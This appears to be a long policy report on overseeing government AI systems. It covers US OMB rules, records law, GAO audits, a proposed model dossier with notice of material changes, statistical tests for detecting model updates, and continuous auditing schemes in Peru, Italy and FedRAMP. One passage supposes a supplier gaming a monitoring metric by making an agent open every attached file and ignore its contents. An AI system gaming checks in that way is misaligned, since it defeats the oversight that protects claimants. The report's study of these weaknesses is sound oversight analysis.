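All four offices use the same button. Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on how much of the file the official then reads, and the assistant is unlikely to record that. Relying on the summary would require testing, an impact assessment and a signature, so officials who know this have a reason to say they read the whole file.

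Agencies already have to interpret this boundary. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026, OPM advised agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That may be a fair reading of M-25-21, but when staff are busy, output meant to support a decision can become the real decision, as with the official who approved the tenant's letter in nine seconds.

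If the provider then replaced the model, and the new one left an important fact out of 2% of the summaries instead of 1%, there would be 770 more faulty summaries a year, or about two for each kind of decision. No office would see enough of them to notice a pattern. The department would probably find the fault only by testing the assistant centrally on a fixed set of files, or by pooling complaints and appeals from all 40 offices.

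An auditor could also sample requests from each office and check which ones led to a decision, but only if the department kept them. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how records law applies to AI inputs, outputs and audit trails. Agencies may dispose of AI-related records only under an approved schedule. But *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies don't have to follow the retention rules when staff use AI for "personal convenience". An official might consider a summary that saved them two hours of reading a convenience, even if they relied on it to decide the appeal. A department could avoid disputes over what counts as convenience by keeping every output that concerns a named person's case.

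### Are there enough people to do the monitoring?

The clearest evidence of a staff shortage comes from the Pentagon. GAO found that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported this in October, eight months after the count, so the office may have hired people since. The shortage matters more there than elsewhere because the Defense Department doesn't publish a list of individual AI uses that outsiders could check. But one office is weak evidence about staffing in the rest of the government.

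Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, called constant human involvement "untenable" and blamed a lack of staff and contractors. He wants AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us", Will reports. This was one official's view at a conference, and it isn't evidence that the department has removed people from any particular decision. For a high-impact use, the department would still need suitable human oversight unless its chief AI officer waived the requirement. The officer could argue that staff cuts had made oversight an unacceptable impediment to critical work. If that argument held, a staff shortage would be a legal reason to waive oversight.

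Other officials describe monitoring that already works. Bill Watkins, who directs federal IT management at the National Nuclear Security Administration, said the agency uses only specific models and monitors them continuously so that it can trust their output. Limiting the models should help, because staff have fewer changes from suppliers to follow. The network monitoring that Rojas relies on could reveal an agent connecting to a database it has no reason to use, but probably not one miscalculating a farm payment. Neither official gave figures for how many faults the monitoring had found or how quickly they were fixed.

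Basic monitoring may not take many people. If someone spent half a day a week on each of the 445 high-impact uses, the whole government would need about 45 full-time staff. A full performance audit of each use, at the 6,000 to 8,000 hours that Canada's audit office reported, would take about 3.1 million hours, or roughly 1,700 people working for a year. Half a day is a guess, and some systems would need much more, but even ten times as much monitoring would take far fewer people than yearly audits of every system. The harder problem is probably getting people with the right skills into each agency.

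### An 18-month audit without the records

An audit can also fail because an agency won't hand over its records. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO examined the access that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had to computer systems at six agencies. The audit covered data access and security, not AI, but an auditor examining an AI agent would need much the same evidence, such as which accounts existed, what they could change and who had approved them.

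GAO established that DOGE's teams had access to more than 23 systems at four agencies, but could not determine how extensive the access was. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that two of the six agencies, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, did not answer GAO's requests. Three others, including the Department of Education, provided some information but withheld more, citing pending litigation or the nature of the information. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration doubted that GAO could lawfully do an audit for a committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, counts two agencies that challenged GAO's authority.

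This audit was unusually political, and Democratic lawmakers had requested it. GAO insists that the law entitles it to the records, and says it routinely obtained this kind of information from these and other agencies in earlier cybersecurity audits. An audit of an ordinary benefits system would probably go better. But 18 months is three times the longest notice that any company in Facchini's study promises before retiring a model, so even if GAO eventually won a dispute, it could be too late to test the system in question. Agencies could reduce this risk by regularly giving an outside auditor copies of permission lists and access logs, before a dispute arises.

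Audits of AI can be out of date even when agencies cooperate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, described the growth in agencies' use of AI from 2023 to 2024, but OMB released the 2025 figures that same month. The delay probably did little harm in this case, because GAO's main advice, that agencies should collect and apply the lessons of past AI purchases, is just as useful whether the government has 1,757 uses of AI or 3,611.

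### A standing file and a public notice

Caputo, who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, first published his proposal in February 2026 and has since revised it. The three-part proposal would change administrative law so that agencies have to document AI systems continuously and courts can enforce that duty.

Each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases would have a "Model and System Dossier". The dossier would describe what the system does, what data it uses, how well it performs for different groups, how the agency tried to make it fail, and who is responsible for it. It would also include a monitoring plan, a log of every change, and any limits the supplier's contract places on inspection. Systems with higher stakes would need more detail. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the documents a court examines when somebody challenges an agency's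 action.

An agency would also have to give public notice of a "material" change to the model, update the dossier and explain the expected effects. Caputo lists four kinds of effect that could make a change material:

- it alters outcomes, such as the share of claims the agency approves
- it alters which factors drive the results
- it affects some groups differently from others
- it replaces the model's basic design instead of just retraining it.

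Under the third part, "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. Claimants could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed.

M-25-21 already requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a significant modification, but it doesn't require them to tell the public about the modification, and a later administration can withdraw the memo. Caputo's version would be harder to ignore because an agency that neglected its dossier could lose in court.

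Caputo reasonably doesn't want a full public consultation for every material change. He notes that officials took three years and processed 700,000 comments to change one number in an air-pollution standard. A supplier could retire several models in that time. But he also argues that when a change materially alters the standard an agency applies, the agency has in effect amended its rule and should follow the ordinary process for doing so. Agencies would therefore have to decide which changes need only a notice and which need the full process, and claimants' lawyers would often disagree with their decisions.

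### Who decides what is material?

The agency would normally be the first to decide whether a change is material, since it runs the system and writes the dossier. Caputo proposes presuming that a change is material if it moves a measured outcome by more than a preset threshold.

Suppose a benefits system decides 500,000 claims a year and approves 60% of them, and the agency has promised to give notice of any update that changes the approval rate by more than two percentage points.

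| Change to the model | New approval rate | Does it cross the threshold? | Effect over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update lowers approvals by 3 points | 57% | Yes | 15,000 more refusals |
| Five updates each lower approvals by 1.5 points | 52.5% | No | 37,500 more refusals |
| One update turns 5% of all claims from approvals into refusals and another 5% from refusals into approvals | 60% | No | 25,000 people lose a benefit and 25,000 others gain one |

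As under the EU Act, small updates can add up without triggering anything. The agency could close this gap by comparing each new version with the last one it told the public about. It could count how many individual decisions change, which would catch the update that leaves the approval rate at 60%.

Caputo's other criteria might also cover that update if its changes mainly affected one group, or if the model had begun to rely on different evidence. He suggests detecting a shift in reasoning by running the same test cases before and after an update and comparing the activity inside the model's neural network. An agency that rents a model usually can't see that activity, so it would have to depend on the supplier or infer the model's reasoning from its answers.

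Comparing approval rates from before and after an update takes a lot of cases. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d, the number needed is about

n = 7.84 × V/d²

V measures how much the results vary by chance. If each version decides a different set of claims and approves about 60% of them, V is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.48. Detecting a change of two percentage points (d = 0.02) takes about 9,400 claims for each version. Even then, a difference might come from a change in who applied.

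If both versions decide the same old claims, V is roughly the share of claims on which their decisions differ. If that share is 4% and the net change is two percentage points, the agency needs only about 780 claims, and it can run the test before anyone's benefit depends on the new version. The agency should also run the old version twice on the same claims to measure how often its decisions change between runs.

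An agency that sets its own threshold can choose one it will never cross. Caputo suggests central review of high-impact systems, perhaps within OMB, and that office could also approve the thresholds. GAO is less suitable because it would later be auditing its own choices. GAO could instead rerun the 780 claims and check whether the agency had reported the results honestly.

### Changes that the supplier doesn't announce

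An agency can't give notice of a change it doesn't know about. The dossier's change log helps only if suppliers tell the agency what they have changed. In its contract rules, OMB only asks agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when vendors add features. A contract could require notice of every change to the model or the software around it, but the agency still wouldn't learn of faults that the supplier hasn't noticed, like Anthropic's in 2025.

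It is also debatable whether the agency has acted at all when a supplier alters a model without telling it. The agency could say that it made no decision and so had nothing to announce. By Caputo's reasoning, the test is whether the standard applied to claimants has changed, and a person refused a benefit is no better off because the supplier made the change. The stronger view is probably that an agency that lets a rented model influence its decisions is responsible for checking that the model still works the same way, because otherwise agencies would have a reason not to check.

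The cheap tests that Chauvin and colleagues developed could first alert the agency to a change. The agency could then run its 780 old claims through the changed model and compare the answers with those it had stored from the earlier version. It has to store those answers in advance because the supplier may no longer offer that version. If the results crossed the threshold, the agency would publish a notice and review the decisions made since the last clean test. That would be about 1,400 claims if a nightly test caught the change at once, but it could be as many as 500,000 if the agency tested only once a year.

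Unannounced model changes make it especially risky for courts to defer to audits. A court might presume that a refusal in November was reasonable because of an audit in March, even though the supplier changed the model in June. The presumption would be safer if it applied only where the agency could show that the model still matched the one the auditors tested.

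## Checks made while the work goes on: Peru, Italy and US cloud security

An audit done in March is better evidence in November if someone has kept repeating its tests. Accounting researchers have studied how to do this since the late 1980s, and some public bodies have moved part of their checking to while the work is going on instead of afterwards. Peru's audit office sends warnings to the managers of unfinished public works. Italy's audit office had a similar power over a large part of public spending. The US government collects monthly security evidence from the companies that sell it cloud services.

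These three schemes are evidence of what happens to auditors and agencies when checks become frequent, though none was designed to supervise AI decisions.

### From accounting to AI

*Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) traces the method to a 1989 paper by Groomer and Murthy and a 1991 paper by Vasarhelyi and Halper, who added a monitoring layer for auditors. Companies had begun to record their transactions in databases, so software could test the records before an auditor visited.

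The auditor starts with a criterion, for example that a second person must approve every payment above €10,000. A programmer turns this into a test, and software runs the test on each new payment or on each night's batch. It sends the exceptions to the auditor, who finds out whether they are errors, fraud or legitimate special cases. The software checks every payment, while a yearly audit checks only a sample.

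To apply this to AI, someone has to write criteria that software can test. Minkkinen and colleagues leave ethical principles out of their definition of continuous AI auditing for this reason. A principle such as "be fair to claimants" would have to be replaced with a rule that software can check every night, such as "flag no age group at more than twice the rate of the comparison group". People may disagree about whether that rule captures fairness.

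In 2022, the researchers scored published tools and frameworks for auditing AI against six criteria, including whether they collected data automatically and repeated their checks regularly. Few were directly suitable for continuous auditing, and many covered only one sector or type of problem. Chauvin and colleagues have since filled part of this gap with cheap tests for model changes.

Minkkinen and colleagues also thought the method would suit internal auditors best, because it needs constant access to the system. This is awkward for government, since internal auditors report to the leaders of the agency they check. An outside audit office could receive the same exceptions, but it would need a standing connection to the agency's systems or a regular copy of the data.

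### Turning a rule into a nightly test

The European standards body ETSI has written a detailed procedure for AI. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) breaks the work into stages, which would look roughly like this for the housing-benefit agent:

1. The city lists the laws, standards and policies that the agent has to meet, including the rule that a decision must take account of the claimant's evidence.
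2. It turns each requirement into a measure with a threshold. For example, the agent must open the attached document in at least 99.5% of cases that have one.
3. Software collects the evidence from the agent's logs.
4. The software compares the result with the threshold and records any failure against the requirement it came from.
5. It updates the agent's status and produces a report with links to the evidence.
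6. The city corrects the fault, and the next round of measurement shows whether the correction worked.

A new round can start on a set date, after a planned update, or when something looks wrong, such as a drop in performance or a shift in the incoming data. People with a stake in the system approve the measures before the first round and again after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

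ETSI's procedure includes changes in requirements, so it covers changes in the law, which the EU AI Act's rule on modifications does not. Under ETSI's procedure, the change from "must" to "may" in Australia's welfare law would have been a reason to review the tests themselves. Someone would still have had to notice that the new word mattered, and DEWR did not.

The provider can run the whole procedure and judge the results itself, or it can give an outside body access to the results. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's software could renew or revoke as new evidence arrives. In every version the provider supplies the evidence, and an outsider who sees only the provider's measurements can't learn much about what it chose not to measure. The NAO had a similar problem when it relied on DWP's own fairness analysis.

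ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't explicitly require this approach, but expects future official standards to do so. Its worked examples are a support assistant that might leak personal data and a demand forecast whose input data drift. They explain the method but don't show whether continuous auditing finds more faults than a yearly audit, or at what cost. Evidence on that has to come from schemes that auditors have actually run, the largest of which is in Peru.

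### Peru: 16,000 checks in a year

For years, Peru's comptroller, the Contraloría General de la República, concentrated on public works that were already finished. In 2017 it tried "control concurrente", or concurrent audit, on reconstruction after flooding caused by El Niño, and it used the method again for the 2019 Pan American Games. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Antes, durante y después de la corrupción* describes the law behind this reform as a shift from punishing officials afterwards to advising them and preventing dishonesty.

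The auditors choose milestones in a project and check the work at each one. They have two working days to plan a check and up to five to carry it out. The agency then has 45 days to correct any problem the auditors report. The comptroller publishes the problems on its website, but the agency doesn't have to follow the auditors' advice.

*Control Concurrente en la Inversión Pública*, an independent evaluation from the Institute of Peruvian Studies (Cruzado, León and colleagues, 2026), is the main account of the scheme. It reports that laws passed in 2021 and 2022 applied concurrent audit to projects above S/10 million (soles) and made the agencies building them pay the comptroller a share of each project's value. A further law lowered the threshold to S/5 million (well over US$1 million) from 2023. The fee began at up to 2% and has been 0.6% since 2025, so an agency building a S/10 million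 school now pays S/60,000. According to *Preguntas frecuentes*, guidance from the finance ministry (MEF), works already under way could also incur the fee if the comptroller asked for it and the agency had spent no more than 80% of the money.

With this income the comptroller expanded its concurrent audits from 224 completed in 2018 to about 8,100 in 2023 and 16,093 in 2024. *Reforma del control concurrente para una inversión pública más eficiente* (Cruzado, León and colleagues, 2026), a shorter booklet on the same evaluation, reports 8,503 staff hours in 2018 and 780,537 in 2024. If those hours cover all the concurrent work, each check took just under 50 hours on average in 2024. One Canadian performance audit takes as many hours as more than 120 of these checks. A check that short can catch a missing permit or cracked concrete, but it is much less likely to establish whether the town needed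 the building.

### Did the warnings help?

According to La Cámara's *Roberto De La Tore*, the comptroller claimed in its own study that concurrent audits of about 1,900 projects between 2018 and 2023 saved S/3,829 million, or roughly S/2 million per project. It also credited the audits with raising projects' financial progress (the share of their budget spent) by 29.2 percentage points.

Cruzado and colleagues tested this with data on 71,245 projects, of which 3,863 had at least one concurrent audit report. They matched projects that had reports with similar projects that had none, and compared their costs and financial progress. Financial progress was about 5 percentage points higher in national projects with reports, 7 points higher in regional ones and 34 points higher in local ones, though another passage of the evaluation gives the lowest figure as 8 points.

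The evaluation's findings on costs were the opposite of those in the comptroller's study. Among projects above S/10.5 million, audited projects had exceeded their original cost estimates by more than their matches had. Below that size, the researchers found no statistically significant effect. So when the legislature lowered the threshold to S/5 million, it extended the scheme to projects where there is no good evidence that it has any effect.

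The researchers don't claim that the audits caused either difference. Auditors may have chosen complicated projects whose costs would have risen anyway. The fee and the staff needed to answer auditors also add to costs. The data don't include the money saved when an audit prevents a collapse ten years later.

The apparent gains in progress are also open to doubt, because auditors can report on a milestone only after a project reaches it. A road that stalls before its first milestone may never get a report, so it stays in the comparison group with little of its money spent. Projects with reports could therefore look faster even if the reports had no effect. Fast spending is also a poor measure of quality, since an agency can pay promptly for bad concrete.

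The interviews were more discouraging than the statistics. Officials said that most reports arrived after the milestone, when correcting the work would mean delay or extra cost, and that some dealt with deviations that posed no real risk to the project. In some regional and local bodies, up to a third of the technical staff spent their time answering the auditors instead of supervising construction, and many reports got no answer. These officials were being audited and had reasons to dislike it, but late reports are a serious weakness in a scheme meant to give early warning.

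### Keeping the scheme going

The comptroller's staff grew from 2,865 in 2017 to 8,095 at the end of 2024. Semana Económica's *El ajuste de la Contraloría* (2025) reported that the office's budget had since fallen from S/1,574 million to S/1,052 million and that about 4,000 auditors had left in the first half of 2025. The magazine concluded that the office had been unable to sustain its reliance on concurrent audit. The new comptroller, César Aguilar, turned to "preventive control", in which auditors recommend ways to restart stalled works and then follow up.

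By 30 June 2026 this had produced 210 reports, and 94 works worth S/3,900 million had restarted, according to Chimbote en Línea's *Control preventivo de Contraloría contribuyó a reactivación de obras públicas* (2026). Some might have restarted without a report. Semana Económica had counted 2,572 stalled works a year earlier, so most are probably still stalled.

Peru still checks mainly while work is in progress. Of the 25,236 reports that the comptroller issued between January and August 2026, 18,465 concerned work in progress, a category that includes concurrent audits, short visits and other checks. Another 6,054 came from audits after the event. In 2025, such audits identified S/763 million in losses and 6,213 officials who might be responsible. In October the comptroller asked Congress for another S/163.4 million for 2027 to recover part of its capacity, according to Gestión's *Contraloría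 pide S/ 163 millones adicionales para recuperar capacidad operativa en 2027* (2026).

If an audit office supervised AI this way, a fee set as a percentage of a project's value would give auditors the most money for the most expensive projects, but the price of software is a bad guide to how much harm it can do. A city could spend very little on an instruction telling an agent to prefer old tax records, and thousands of tenants could lose money as a result. A costly system for booking meeting rooms would generate a large audit fee even though it could do little harm.

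### Italy: the government withdraws the power

Since 2009, Italian law has allowed the Court of Auditors (Corte dei conti) to check programmes while they are in progress. A 2020 decree-law applied this power to the main plans for supporting and reviving the economy. If the court found serious mismanagement or long, unjustified delays in paying out money, it had to tell the ministry at once, and the finding could count against the senior official responsible. An agency in Peru, by contrast, could leave a concurrent audit report unanswered.

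The court set up a special panel for this work. In spring 2023 the panel criticised delays in projects under Italy's recovery plan, a programme of about €190 billion financed with EU grants and loans. The delayed projects included electric car charging points and hydrogen refuelling stations. Within weeks, Giorgia Meloni's government proposed exempting the plan from concurrent audit, and Parliament approved the exemption in June. The same law extended a temporary protection under which officials were generally liable for losses only if they had caused them deliberately or by failing to act.

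The government argued that concurrent audit duplicated other checks. The court would still audit the plan and report on it to Parliament at least twice a year, and the European Commission checked whether Italy had reached agreed targets before paying each instalment. Ministers also worried that officials would avoid making decisions they might be punished for, which Italians call "fear of signing". Italy stood to lose EU money if this made it miss its deadlines.

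The court's magistrates replied that the government was weakening scrutiny just when the country was spending an unusually large sum. They saw concurrent audit as a way to correct projects while there was still time, so removing it could make delays worse. A half-yearly report to Parliament is useful but may arrive after a deadline has passed.

Both sides had a reasonable case, but neither had a measurement of whether the panel's findings had sped up or slowed down projects. The timing looks bad for the government, though it doesn't prove that the criticism was the motive. Early warnings embarrass people who are still in office and responsible for the project, so a similar check on AI would be fragile if those people could also change the auditor's powers. Peru's legislature has been less direct, but Cruzado and colleagues count about two changes a year to the rules on concurrent audit.

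### FedRAMP: monthly evidence from cloud companies

The United States has a longer-running scheme for checking cloud services, which let agencies store data and run software on a company's machines. The government created the scheme, called FedRAMP, in 2011 so that each agency would not have to review the same service from scratch. An accredited outside assessor tests a service before approval and again every year. Between those tests, the company scans its own systems for known weaknesses and every month gives agencies the results and an updated list of unfixed flaws.

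FedRAMP's traditional rules give the company 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low-risk one. These deadlines are at least as useful as the monthly scans, since they limit how long a fix can take and are set before the flaw is found. DEWR had no such deadline when lawyers questioned its cancellations.

FedRAMP has also had to decide which changes need a new review. A company used to need approval before any significant change, so paperwork could delay even a security improvement. In 2025 FedRAMP began replacing approvals with notices. A company can do routine maintenance without telling anyone, but it must report ordinary improvements after making them and announce any change that transforms the service before making it.

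This is close to what agencies need from the suppliers of language models, but the company classifies its own changes, and it classifies them by their effect on security. A replacement model that wrongly rejected more benefit claims might protect claimants' data just as well as the old one, so the classification could miss the problem. FedRAMP has given priority to approving AI services since 2025, but its approval does not show whether their answers are right.

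A newer version of the scheme, FedRAMP 20x, began in March 2025. It replaces much of the written description of a company's security with indicators that software can check, such as whether every employee logs in by a method that resists phishing. The company shares the results in a form that other computers can read, so an agency no longer has to rely on a written description that may be months old.

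The results published so far are mostly about speed. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, reported more than 100 approvals in the 2025 financial year, over twice as many as the year before, and said the wait for a final review had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks. Most of those approvals came through the traditional route, so automated evidence can't explain much of the improvement. Faster approval helps agencies and suppliers, but it doesn't show that flaws are found earlier. A better test would compare how long serious flaws remain unfixed in services under each version.

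### When auditors have to judge their own advice

Auditors who intervene early may later have to assess their own advice. Suppose auditors warn the city in May that its agent asks the tax agency for a tenant's income without naming a month, and suggest that the agent always request the latest month. The city agrees, but the tax agency has no monthly figures for self-employed people, so the agent stops processing their claims. In the yearly audit, the same auditors would have to report that their suggestion had caused the fault. They would probably be tempted to blame how the city carried it out.

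The auditors could avoid much of this by describing the fault and leaving the remedy to the city. The audit office could also publish the May warning and give the yearly audit to other staff. Companies' internal auditors have the same difficulty. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, warn that people drawn from technical teams may audit controls they recently helped to design, and recommend a cooling-off period. A large audit office can manage a cooling-off period more easily than one with only two people who understand language models.

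Ordinary auditors already run this risk when they discuss problems with agencies before publishing a report. It would be hard to defend staying silent about a fault that is costing tenants money in order to remain impartial for next spring's audit. Auditors should probably be free to tell an agency what is wrong but not to approve its solution, because only approval threatens their impartiality.

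In Peru the complaint was almost the reverse. Cruzado and colleagues found that the fee had protected the comptroller from political pressure over its budget but had also isolated it from the agencies, which had no regular meetings with auditors to clarify what they wanted. The researchers recommend such meetings. These would make the warnings more useful but the auditors somewhat less independent, and that trade-off may be unavoidable.

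Money can also compromise an auditor. Semana Económica reported that Peru's comptroller would receive 0.6% of the value of any stalled project that it helped to restart. The office would therefore gain from restarting a badly planned hospital, even if the best advice were to abandon it.

### Blame, narrow measures and too many warnings

Officials can treat a concurrent auditor's silence as permission. If auditors check an agent five times in a year and raise no concern, a manager whose agent ignored payslips can say that the auditors saw nothing wrong. Cruzado and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a manager under pressure from a politician or contractor to break the rules can point to the auditors, and honest managers are less likely to be blamed for problems that someone could have spotted earlier. But this protection is fair only if the auditors examined the matter in question.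 Each report should therefore state what the auditors examined and left out, and the agency's own manager should still sign for the decision to keep the system running.

Continuous checks also favour what is easy to count. In Peru, people interviewed for the evaluation thought the comptroller had come to treat the number of reports as a sign of productivity. Similarly, if a city reports every month that its agent opened 99.7% of attached documents, staff will work on the remaining 0.3% and might never check whether the agent correctly interprets the documents it opens. A supplier could also raise the figure by making the agent open every file and ignore the contents.

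Advocates of continuous auditing partly answer this by reviewing the measures as well as the results. ETSI's procedure includes such a review, but mainly at the start and after significant changes. It would be safer for an outside auditor to question the measures every year, even if nothing has changed, and to replace some of them without warning. Auditors should also keep reading some randomly chosen cases in full.

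Warnings help only if staff have time to act on them. Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. In Peru, where people issued the warnings, agencies moved engineers from construction sites to paperwork or didn't reply. Cruzado and colleagues suggest a preliminary step to separate minor observations from serious risks, and lighter checks for simpler projects. An agency introducing alarms for an AI system could begin with the few that would justify stopping payments, and add others only when staff are clearing the existing ones within a few days.

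None of these objections justifies testing a fast-moving system only once a year. But frequent checks are expensive when they need people, and they can distract agencies from their work, so it makes sense to check some parts of a system far more often than others.

### Matching the check to the speed of change

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside audits of the companies developing the most capable AI models should check each thing they examine as often as it changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance, safety culture and security arrangements in depth once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest, such as the model's behaviour and settings.

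Gomez and colleagues give a reason to expect this to work. They conclude that audit findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who has authority over decisions last longest. Auditing decision authority is also the cheapest, since it mostly takes interviews and documents.

The same principle could apply to a government deployer. The table shows one possible plan for the housing-benefit agent.

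| What can change | How fast | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent handles cases | Daily | Nightly search for unopened documents and conflicting incomes | City, with exceptions copied to the audit office |
| The supplier's model | Every few months, sometimes without notice | Hourly test for changes, then a rerun of old cases after an alarm | City |
| Instructions and permissions | Whenever staff edit them | Review before the edit takes effect | Someone at the city who didn't write it |
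| Housing-benefit law | About once a year | Comparison of the agent's instructions with the new wording before it applies | City's lawyers |
| Results for different groups of tenants | Over several months | Quarterly comparison, including people who were refused | City, using a method the audit office has examined |
| Contract, responsibilities and power to stop the agent | Every few years | Full audit once a year, including a test of whether the other checks work | Audit office |

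The city does most of this work. The audit office would need access to the exceptions and enough technical skill to plant a few faulty cases and see whether the city finds them, but it would not need a team watching the agent every night.

The frequency of audits should depend on the level of risk and uncertainty as well as the speed of change, as Brundage and colleagues argue. The formula for the best audit interval similarly takes account of harm. The city might change the agent's payment limit only once in three years, but if that change raises it from €50 to €5,000, a yearly audit could come eleven months too late.

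Slow-moving arrangements can also fail without any visible change. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit agency that had a huge data breach in 2017. It had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but it did not fix known weaknesses in its software. An auditor who read only the policies would have been reassured. At the city, the yearly audit should include an unannounced exercise in which the official with the power to stop the agent has to use it.

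Some events need more than an automatic test and can't wait for the yearly audit. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews, which give limited assurance on a single subject within six to eight weeks. If Anthropic supplied the city's model and gave its minimum 60 days' notice before retiring it, a review of that length would just fit within the notice period.

Brundage and colleagues also propose that each audit finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and expire automatically if one of them changes. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should count. If the rule were too strict, a supplier that makes small updates every week could leave an agency with no valid findings. One solution is to attach conditions to each finding separately. If the city's supplier replaced the model in June, the March finding on the agent's accuracy would lapse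 until the city had rerun its old cases. The finding that the agent can't pay out more than €50 would stand, because the payment system enforces that limit whichever model is running.
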